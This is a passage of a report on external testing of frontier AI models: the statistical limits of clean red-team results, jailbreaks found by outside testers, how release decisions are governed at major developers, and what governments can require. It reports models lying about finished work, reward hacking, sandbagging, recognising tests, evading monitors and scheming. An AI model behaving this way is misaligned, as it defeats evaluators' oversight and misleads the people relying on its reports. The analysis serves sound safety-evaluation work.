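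Persuasion studies can also take too long to finish before a release. Velez and colleagues began enrolling participants in June 2026 and published in late November. A developer could run a one-conversation experiment in the few weeks before a release, but not a study of the effects of months of use.

Some of the harm depends on things that don't exist before release, such as a propagandist's accounts, audience and budget. This supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, at least for influence operations. The argument is much weaker if the company causes the problem. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company that deliberately changed its chatbot's politics would be unlikely to report itself, so someone outside the company has to check.

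### Who can do the testing

Testing persuasion requires different experts from the virologists and hackers who do most outside testing. Psychologists can help distinguish manipulation from a strong argument. Google consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics when it chose its eight techniques. Political scientists know how to run experiments on voters and how often impressive survey results shrink in real campaigns. Fact-checkers can judge whether a persuasive model's claims are true.

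Regional knowledge is just as important. A tester has to know which rumours are circulating, which groups are vulnerable and what a threat sounds like in the local language. Election monitors can spot mistakes that a psychologist might miss, such as a wrong registration deadline. Shortly before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

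Outsiders can do much of this work with released models. Velez and colleagues ran their whole study on the public versions of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Civil-society groups could also ask popular chatbots the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes. Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind because a chatbot's covert persuasion leaves evidence in its replies.

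Only developers can still see some of the most useful information, such as how often users discuss politics across the whole service and whether a group of accounts is working together. Most social scientists also can't get models before release, though UK AISI, whose staff worked on both large political experiments, gets some.

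## How far can a reassuring result be trusted?

Several of the results so far were reassuring. For example, four outside organisations found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, and testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Finding no danger is usually weaker evidence than finding one, because the testers may have missed something. The evidence is stronger if they would very probably have found the danger if it existed.

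### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose testers send a model 300 independent harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't say it is zero.

If n independent attempts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many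 patients they studied and for how long.

A limit of 1% may be far too high for a catastrophic risk. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Rarer failures are also very easy to miss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without a single failure:

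| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a popular public set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed contains 2,100. Sets of this size work well for detecting failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but not once in 10,000. These rarer failures matter because a popular model may handle billions of requests a day.

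Testers can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model almost always refuses it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to make predictions about 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

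This method improves on counting failures, but across all the misuse tests, about a third of its forecasts were too low. It also assumes that later prompts will resemble the tested ones, so it can't predict what a determined attacker will invent.

### Attackers who learn

The rule of three has a similar weakness, because it assumes that attempts are independent and typical of what the model will face. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations, even a weak correlation between their results (0.1) can make 300 prompts equivalent to about 88 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

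Testing random prompts can understate the risk from an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who try 300 at random have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who studies the refusals and keeps changing the wording may eventually find a prompt that works. By reusing it, the attacker can then succeed nearly every time, even though the average failure rate across all prompts is still one in 10,000.

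UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's system card. If they had stopped after five, they might have reported finding none. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original tests had found attack success rates near zero.

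Testers who adapt are much more useful than a fixed list of prompts, but the rule of three doesn't apply to their individual attempts. Kaur points out that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial would require someone to start again without seeing the first expert's work. For the same reason, 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 can't be converted into an upper limit on its failure rate.

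### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result is strong evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would have been much less likely to produce it. Suppose a team can break 90% of models with poor safeguards but only 10% of models with good ones. If it fails to break a new model, that failure is nine times as likely with good safeguards as with poor ones. But if the team can still break 90% of models with poor safeguards and can also break 85% of those with good ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with good safeguards, which makes it very weak evidence that the safeguards are good.

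Testers can partly estimate how far to trust a reassuring result by using a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability or weakness. If they can't find the problem there, not finding it in a new model means little. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the problem. OpenAI could have made the clean result for GPT-6 Astra much more informative by reporting how often the same four organisations had broken GPT-5.6 Sol.

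A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts in a test as one that fails on 1%. But a model that fails on 0.05% is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as one that fails on 0.1%, so a developer who sees a pass learns almost nothing about which of those two rates is right.

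How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should approve the release only if testing lowers the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100 or less. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100 and a safe one half as often, that requires 915 prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 10,000 and the safe one still half as often, it requires about 92,000. For much rarer failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

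### Distorted scores

These calculations assume that the testers scored each attempt correctly and that the model showed its full capability. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations describes several ways these assumptions can fail. Errors that lower a capability score are the most worrying, because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

Weak elicitation is one such error, as UK AISI's cyber ranges showed when models were given larger token budgets. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to test its models' capabilities at least once through Codex, so that nobody relies only on a score from a more basic setup.

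Refusals can also lower a score, and may have done so when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on its tacit knowledge questions. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples were affected by refusals.

Broken tasks can make a score too high or too low. A missing file or a wrong answer key can make a capable model fail, while an answer left in the test files can let a weak one pass. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to check for routinely, but its playbook includes no figure for how much they change results.

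The playbook also lacks a figure for contamination, which happens when the test questions were in the model's training data or the model can find them online. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, but it can make a model look safer than it is in a safeguard test. A model trained on well-known attacks may refuse all of them but still comply with a new one, so a perfect score on a public set of jailbreaks is weak evidence of safety.

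Reward hacking, or scoring through shortcuts, also inflates capability scores. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After staff reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR had even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same harness.

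Testers can't rely on a model's own account of its work either. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is harder to correct because the model itself may be hiding its ability. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. This gave the model an incentive to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%.

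In 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of treating the task as a possible alignment test. Some samples explicitly called it a sandbagging test. In the same task without the incentive to fail, the figure was 0%. The result therefore looks very reassuring, but GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly either because it had no tendency to sandbag or because it detected Apollo's test.

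In the other 48% of samples, the model showed no clear suspicion that it was being tested. Even if every wrong answer came from this group, the model would still have been right about 99% of the time within it. This makes it slightly less likely that recognising the test explains the good behaviour, although the model could have recognised the test without writing so.

Other models have given more cause for concern. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the group's findings on each model it has assessed. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before.

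Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo's early tests found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Declining was sensible because many readers would have taken an accurate report of "no serious problems found" as evidence that the model was safe.

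A fall in the recognition rate is also hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a possible alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or just mentioned them less often. The rate also seems to depend heavily on the model version or the choice of tests, since GPT-5.5's system card gives an overall rate of 22.1%.

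If GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contains nothing suspicious, that is weaker evidence of honest effort than it was for earlier models. According to OpenAI's safety overview, when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. This shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when pushed to, but not that it does so in ordinary tests.

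METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out.

### The tested version and the released version

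Even a sound result may not apply to the system that is released. After UK AISI found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times and sent the institute a new version to check. That version had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't replace a second attempt by UK AISI, which had already jailbroken the model.

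Developers also use results from one product as evidence about another. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that applies more computing power to each answer. OpenAI treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro and tests Pro separately where the setting might change the risk. This saves a lot of work but relies on OpenAI correctly guessing where the setting matters.

Even tests of a single model can use different settings. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured harmful content at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capabilities at the highest. Both choices make sense, but the model may refuse harmful requests more or less often when it reasons for longer.

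That update came only weeks after GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. A small update can undo earlier progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models became much harder to break between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but lost most of that gain in Fable 5.1.

A result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. People start using the model for different things, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests on typical conversations reflect only one moment. Someone may also build a better harness that lets the model finish tasks it used to fail. A reassuring capability result should therefore come with a list of changes that would require a new test, such as access to new tools.

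### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues directed the charge of "security theater" at sweeping public claims for red teaming, which they thought did more to calm regulators than to solve the problem. All these weaknesses seem to support extending the charge to red teaming itself, but Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use it effectively in private.

A study of six red-teaming exercises found good reasons to be cautious about reassuring results. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether developers had fixed the problems. None of the exercises led a developer to withhold a model, but this is only limited evidence that the findings had no effect, because a developer can fix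 a fault and then release the model.

But every exercise also found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Finding a real fault is useful even if the testers can't rule out others. For example, UK AISI's more recent jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change its safeguards.

Kaur gives a similar answer to people who dismiss safety tests altogether. Early drug trials were often too small to find serious side effects, but researchers kept running trials and calculated how much a trial of a given size could show. It is fair to call a safety test theatre when a company announces that testers found nothing and doesn't explain how hard they looked.

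### What a report should disclose

Even precise numbers can be hard to use. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would get one. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on frontier models and found only one harm rate with exact figures for both the failures and the total.

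OpenAI's playbook lists what outside evaluators should report, and Kaur and Feffer and colleagues add useful items.

| What to disclose | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Whether the test measures maximum ability, compares models or checks safeguards | OpenAI |
| The tasks | Enough detail to show which skills or failures the test covers | OpenAI |
| The tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | OpenAI |
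| The budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost, including cost per success where relevant | OpenAI |
| The elicitation | How testers drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim | OpenAI |
| Checks for distortion | How testers looked for refusals, contamination, reward hacking and sandbagging, and how they adjusted the score | OpenAI |
| The count | Number of independent trials, number of failures and the upper limit on the failure rate | Kaur |
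| The test's sensitivity | How often the same method finds the problem in a model known to have it, and how often it raises a false alarm | Kaur |
| The testers | Their expertise, possible blind spots and incentives | Feffer and colleagues |
| The gaps | Important risks that the testers knowingly left out | Feffer and colleagues |

OpenAI's list would let readers judge how a tester got a score. It helps less with judging a clean result, because it doesn't include an upper limit or a positive control. Kaur also wants developers to choose their criteria before seeing the results, so they can't change the standard afterwards. If a danger is too rare for any practical test to rule out, Kaur wants the report to state this and name the other evidence the developer is relying on.

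Common standards are at an early stage. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Under it, evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing, but it doesn't specify which kinds of access different tests need. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors.

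Some details should remain private, such as a working jailbreak or the questions in a biological test. But a developer can publish the number of trials, the testers' budget and the version they tested without giving an attacker much help. Feffer and colleagues make the same point about costs, and found no full account of them in any of the six cases they studied. Cost figures would also help outside groups judge whether they could afford to repeat a test.

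## How do findings change a release?

An outside tester can report a problem, but the developer decides whether to fix it, restrict who can use the model, delay the release or accept the risk. Outsiders' findings often lead to fixes, but decisions about whether and when to release a model seem to depend mostly on the developer's own evidence.

### From a tester's report to a decision

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. When an outside team reports a jailbreak, OpenAI first checks whether the attack is repeatable and whether the answers would really help an attacker. This triage can eliminate most reports, as it did with those from the biologists who tested GPT-5.

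How OpenAI handles a finding depends on its type. Under its Preparedness Framework, evidence about a model's abilities goes into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee that OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the results. If they are unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study by outsiders. The committee considers all the evidence together, so a high score alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule out that possibility.

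A jailbreak is evidence about safeguards, so it belongs in a second document, the Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI suggests measuring, among other things, how much effort red teamers need to break a safeguard and how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak.

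The company can then repair the fault, for example by training the model to refuse the attack or training a monitor to recognise it. Ideally the same testers try again, because a repair may fail or stop only the exact wording they reported. Retesting isn't always possible. For example, a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes better safeguards or a limited release more likely than a cancelled launch.

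The chief executive, or a person they choose, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described how this committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, and one of its first tasks was to review the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model.

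OpenAI then publishes the main results and its reasons for releasing the model, usually in a system card, though it may leave out sensitive details. Its Governance Framework also requires a written explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable and what might make that explanation out of date. The second part could be very useful to outside testers, who would learn from it which later findings ought to reopen the decision.

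Outsiders mostly contribute near the beginning of this process. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence, but it doesn't have to, and the experts have no vote. A tester who disagrees with OpenAI's rating of a finding has no formal way to appeal.

### What the frameworks require

The leading developers' frameworks largely let them decide whether to seek outside evidence. OpenAI will arrange outside tests of a model's dangerous capabilities if it thinks the release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". It has a similar condition for outside tests of safeguards, which it is most likely to seek for models above its "High" threshold. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

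Anthropic has a firmer requirement, but it applies to few situations. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. It must get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions properly. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called this "a very high bar" when the rule was new. But in November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected, so the rule may soon apply.

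Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company, can also demand an outside review. It gained this power and the right to approve the reviewers in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

These reviews may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it usually seeks informal outside feedback on a draft, and it may later require the full review to finish before the board sees the report.

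The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of Google's own governance bodies had to find the safety case adequate before a general release. Google could consult outsiders where it thought this appropriate. It has sometimes done more, for example by arranging several outside assessments of Gemini 3.

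| Developer | When it must seek outside evidence | Who decides | Who may overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When it thinks a release warrants outside tests and they are feasible | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | When a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Trust asks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
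| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | When it considers this appropriate | An internal governance body | No outside body |

None of the three companies has to follow an outside tester's advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar discretion across the industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and they tended to say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

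A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for the best practices combined (75%). It is also the easiest area to improve, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without solving any technical problem. But the scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

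### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 shows how much outsiders can achieve within these limits. It began in May 2025, before either was released. ChatGPT Agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, so the company needed strong safeguards before launch.

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in roughly weekly rounds. UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards and reported what got through, OpenAI made changes, and UK AISI attacked again. Repeating the rounds let UK AISI check whether a repair had worked and whether it had created another weakness. A single test just before launch would have left little time to fix any faults it found.

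When GPT-5 launched in August, OpenAI was still working on a fix for the one jailbreak that had got past every layer of its safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI can justify a release by arguing that people can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The jailbreak, which UK AISI had found, weakened the first argument, so OpenAI relied on the second, arguing that its monitoring would have caught anyone developing the jailbreak on an ordinary account.

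This is a reasonable defence against someone who has to discover the attack by trial and error. It is much weaker against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person, because they could use it without the failed attempts that would have given them away. The risk therefore depended heavily on how quickly OpenAI finished the repair.

Outsiders supplied the most important evidence about the weakness, and OpenAI's staff decided that the weakness was tolerable. OpenAI has since said that its work with UK AISI and CAISI, including on biological safeguards, led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. This is plausible because UK AISI's attacks exposed specific faults that OpenAI could fix. But without scores for the same attacks before and after the changes, it is hard to tell how much safer the products became.

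### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These included filters for dangerous biological requests, controls on who could be exempt from the filters, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model could do this.

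Anthropic's own tests provided most of the evidence for this decision. Outsiders helped with some of them, including the trial in which Deloitte graded plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as the ones this decision put in place.

Deciding that a model falls below a threshold has become harder since then. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. An extra report or a precautionary safeguard is a sensible response to unclear evidence and usually burdens a developer far less than holding back the model.

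### Apollo's advice on an early version

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use within the company, because it schemed and deceived so often.

Anthropic did not release that version to the public. It changed the model in later training and concluded from its own tests that the final version was roughly as deceptive as other models already on the market. Apollo's warning may have influenced the changes, but Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests of early versions and might have fixed them anyway. The evidence that the final model was good enough to release came from Anthropic's staff.

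Outsiders had a clearer effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio noticed a drop in refusals, and OpenAI corrected it. The fault was specific and easy to reproduce, so it was much easier to act on than a general tendency to deceive.

### Limited access and delays

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic seems to have based this decision mainly on its own evidence. UK AISI's cyber range tests independently supported Anthropic's view that the model was unusually capable.

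OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Astra was still in development, but the framework requires strong safeguards for a "Critical" model even at that stage.

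OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether it could build attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it made a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

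On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and that the stronger protections now reduced the risk enough to launch the model. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

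OpenAI did not say whether the experts in these assessments came from outside the company. Irregular and UK AISI also tested Astra, but the public account of the rating relies on OpenAI's own evaluations and the expert-led tests. UK AISI's strongest evidence for the rating came from the Zero Energy range in December, weeks after Astra went on sale.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before it had any model at the "Critical" level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting them in mid-August. OpenAI appears to have rated and cleared Astra under the old version. It did add protections that the old rules did not spell out, but outsiders had no settled standard for judging whether they were enough.

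### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

In none of these cases did outside findings alone stop a release.

| Model | What happened | Who supplied the deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Released with stricter protections | Mostly Anthropic's staff, with some outside help |
| Claude Opus 4, early version | Apollo advised against release; Anthropic released a later version | Apollo for the warning, Anthropic's staff for the release |
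| GPT-5 | Released while OpenAI was still fixing a jailbreak | UK AISI for the weakness, OpenAI's staff for the release |
| GPT-5.5 | Released without UK AISI confirming that the final safeguards worked | UK AISI for the weakness, mostly OpenAI's staff for the release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access limited to selected organisations | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, then released with limits on its cyber abilities | OpenAI's evaluations and experts it did not identify |
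| GPT-6.2 Astra | Corrected before release | SecureBio |

Apollo's advice came closest to stopping or delaying a release, but it concerned a version that Anthropic later changed. A developer might never announce that it postponed or dropped a model after an outside report, so the public record could leave out some of the strongest effects. Governments have more power than private testers and have forced developers to withdraw or delay models.

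Outside testing can be useful even when it doesn't stop a release. A developer that can fix a problem has little reason to cancel the release, and a fixed model is usually a good result for everyone. But if the developer could not fix a serious problem, or disputed how serious it was, an outside tester could do little more than try to persuade the developer or publicize the finding, and its contract may limit what it can make public.

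### Commercial pressure

The people who decide on a release are also responsible for the company's success. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and chooses its members, or has a delegate do so. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. They found little such oversight in AI companies, and seven of the 12 they assessed scored zero for internal audit.

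Competition also affects the rules themselves. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model for as long as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

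OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument has some merit, because one company's restraint achieves less if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each needs only to be a little safer than its worst competitor, they could all end up much less safe than any of them intended. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's requirement for board approval make this less likely, though each company judges for itself how its rivals compare.

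Staffing is another possible sign of pressure. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, but it matters because somebody has to understand testers' reports well enough to act on them.

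There is also good evidence that developers will accept delays and added expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on models the company planned to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It took these measures in response to the early evidence about Astra, which came from its own assessments, and the breach of Hugging Face. A company may find it harder to discount its own findings or a real incident than a warning from a tester.

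### Findings that arrive after launch

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests. The pause came before any public launch, but a model with millions of customers could fail in similar ways.

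A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a finding made after release by changing the filters, closing accounts, limiting features or withdrawing the model. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI must reassess the risk if it has good reason to think its original case for release no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. But at its six-monthly check, it can skip updating its report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old one.

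Late findings can also influence the next release. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks testers find and tries them on new models, so an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol could lead to a fix in Astra. People using GPT-5.6 Sol benefit only if OpenAI fixes that model too.

### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. The developer also loses most of the safeguards that could justify releasing a closed model with a known weakness. It can't monitor conversations on other people's computers or ban a user who asks for help with a weapon. The model can still refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train it to comply.

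The decision therefore depends much more on what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and its testers are supposed to try training the model further, as an attacker might. This is why it trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss and asked outsiders to review its methods.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open-source model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). It published the model on 5 August. The delay was OpenAI's own decision, and once the model was published, no finding could have kept it out of circulation.

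An open-weight model may also become more dangerous after its release. Someone could build a better harness for it or find a more effective way to train it, and the developer could not stop them. A developer should therefore want a wider safety margin than it would for a closed model. If the model scores just below a danger threshold, a modest improvement by its users could push it past that threshold.

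A careless release can also affect other companies' decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges how much risk a new model adds, it considers dangerous models that other developers have already released. The developer of a closed model could later fix or withdraw it, which would reduce that background risk. But a dangerous open-weight model would remain available, and rivals could keep citing it to argue that their own models add little risk.

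## What can governments require, see and block?

Developers' frameworks leave nearly every release decision to the developers' own executives. A government could limit that freedom by making developers give outside testers access, by seeing test results before a release, or by stopping the release. The European Union has the clearest legal powers to do these things, the United States has intervened most forcefully, and Britain depends on the developers' consent.

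| | Must a developer admit outside testers? | Does the government see results before release? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Only if the developer takes part in a voluntary programme | It has no licensing power, but it used export controls to force two models off the market |
| European Union | Usually, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice | It receives a report by about the time of release | It can't require approval in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |
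| United Kingdom | No | Only if the developer agrees | It has no specific power to do so |

### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

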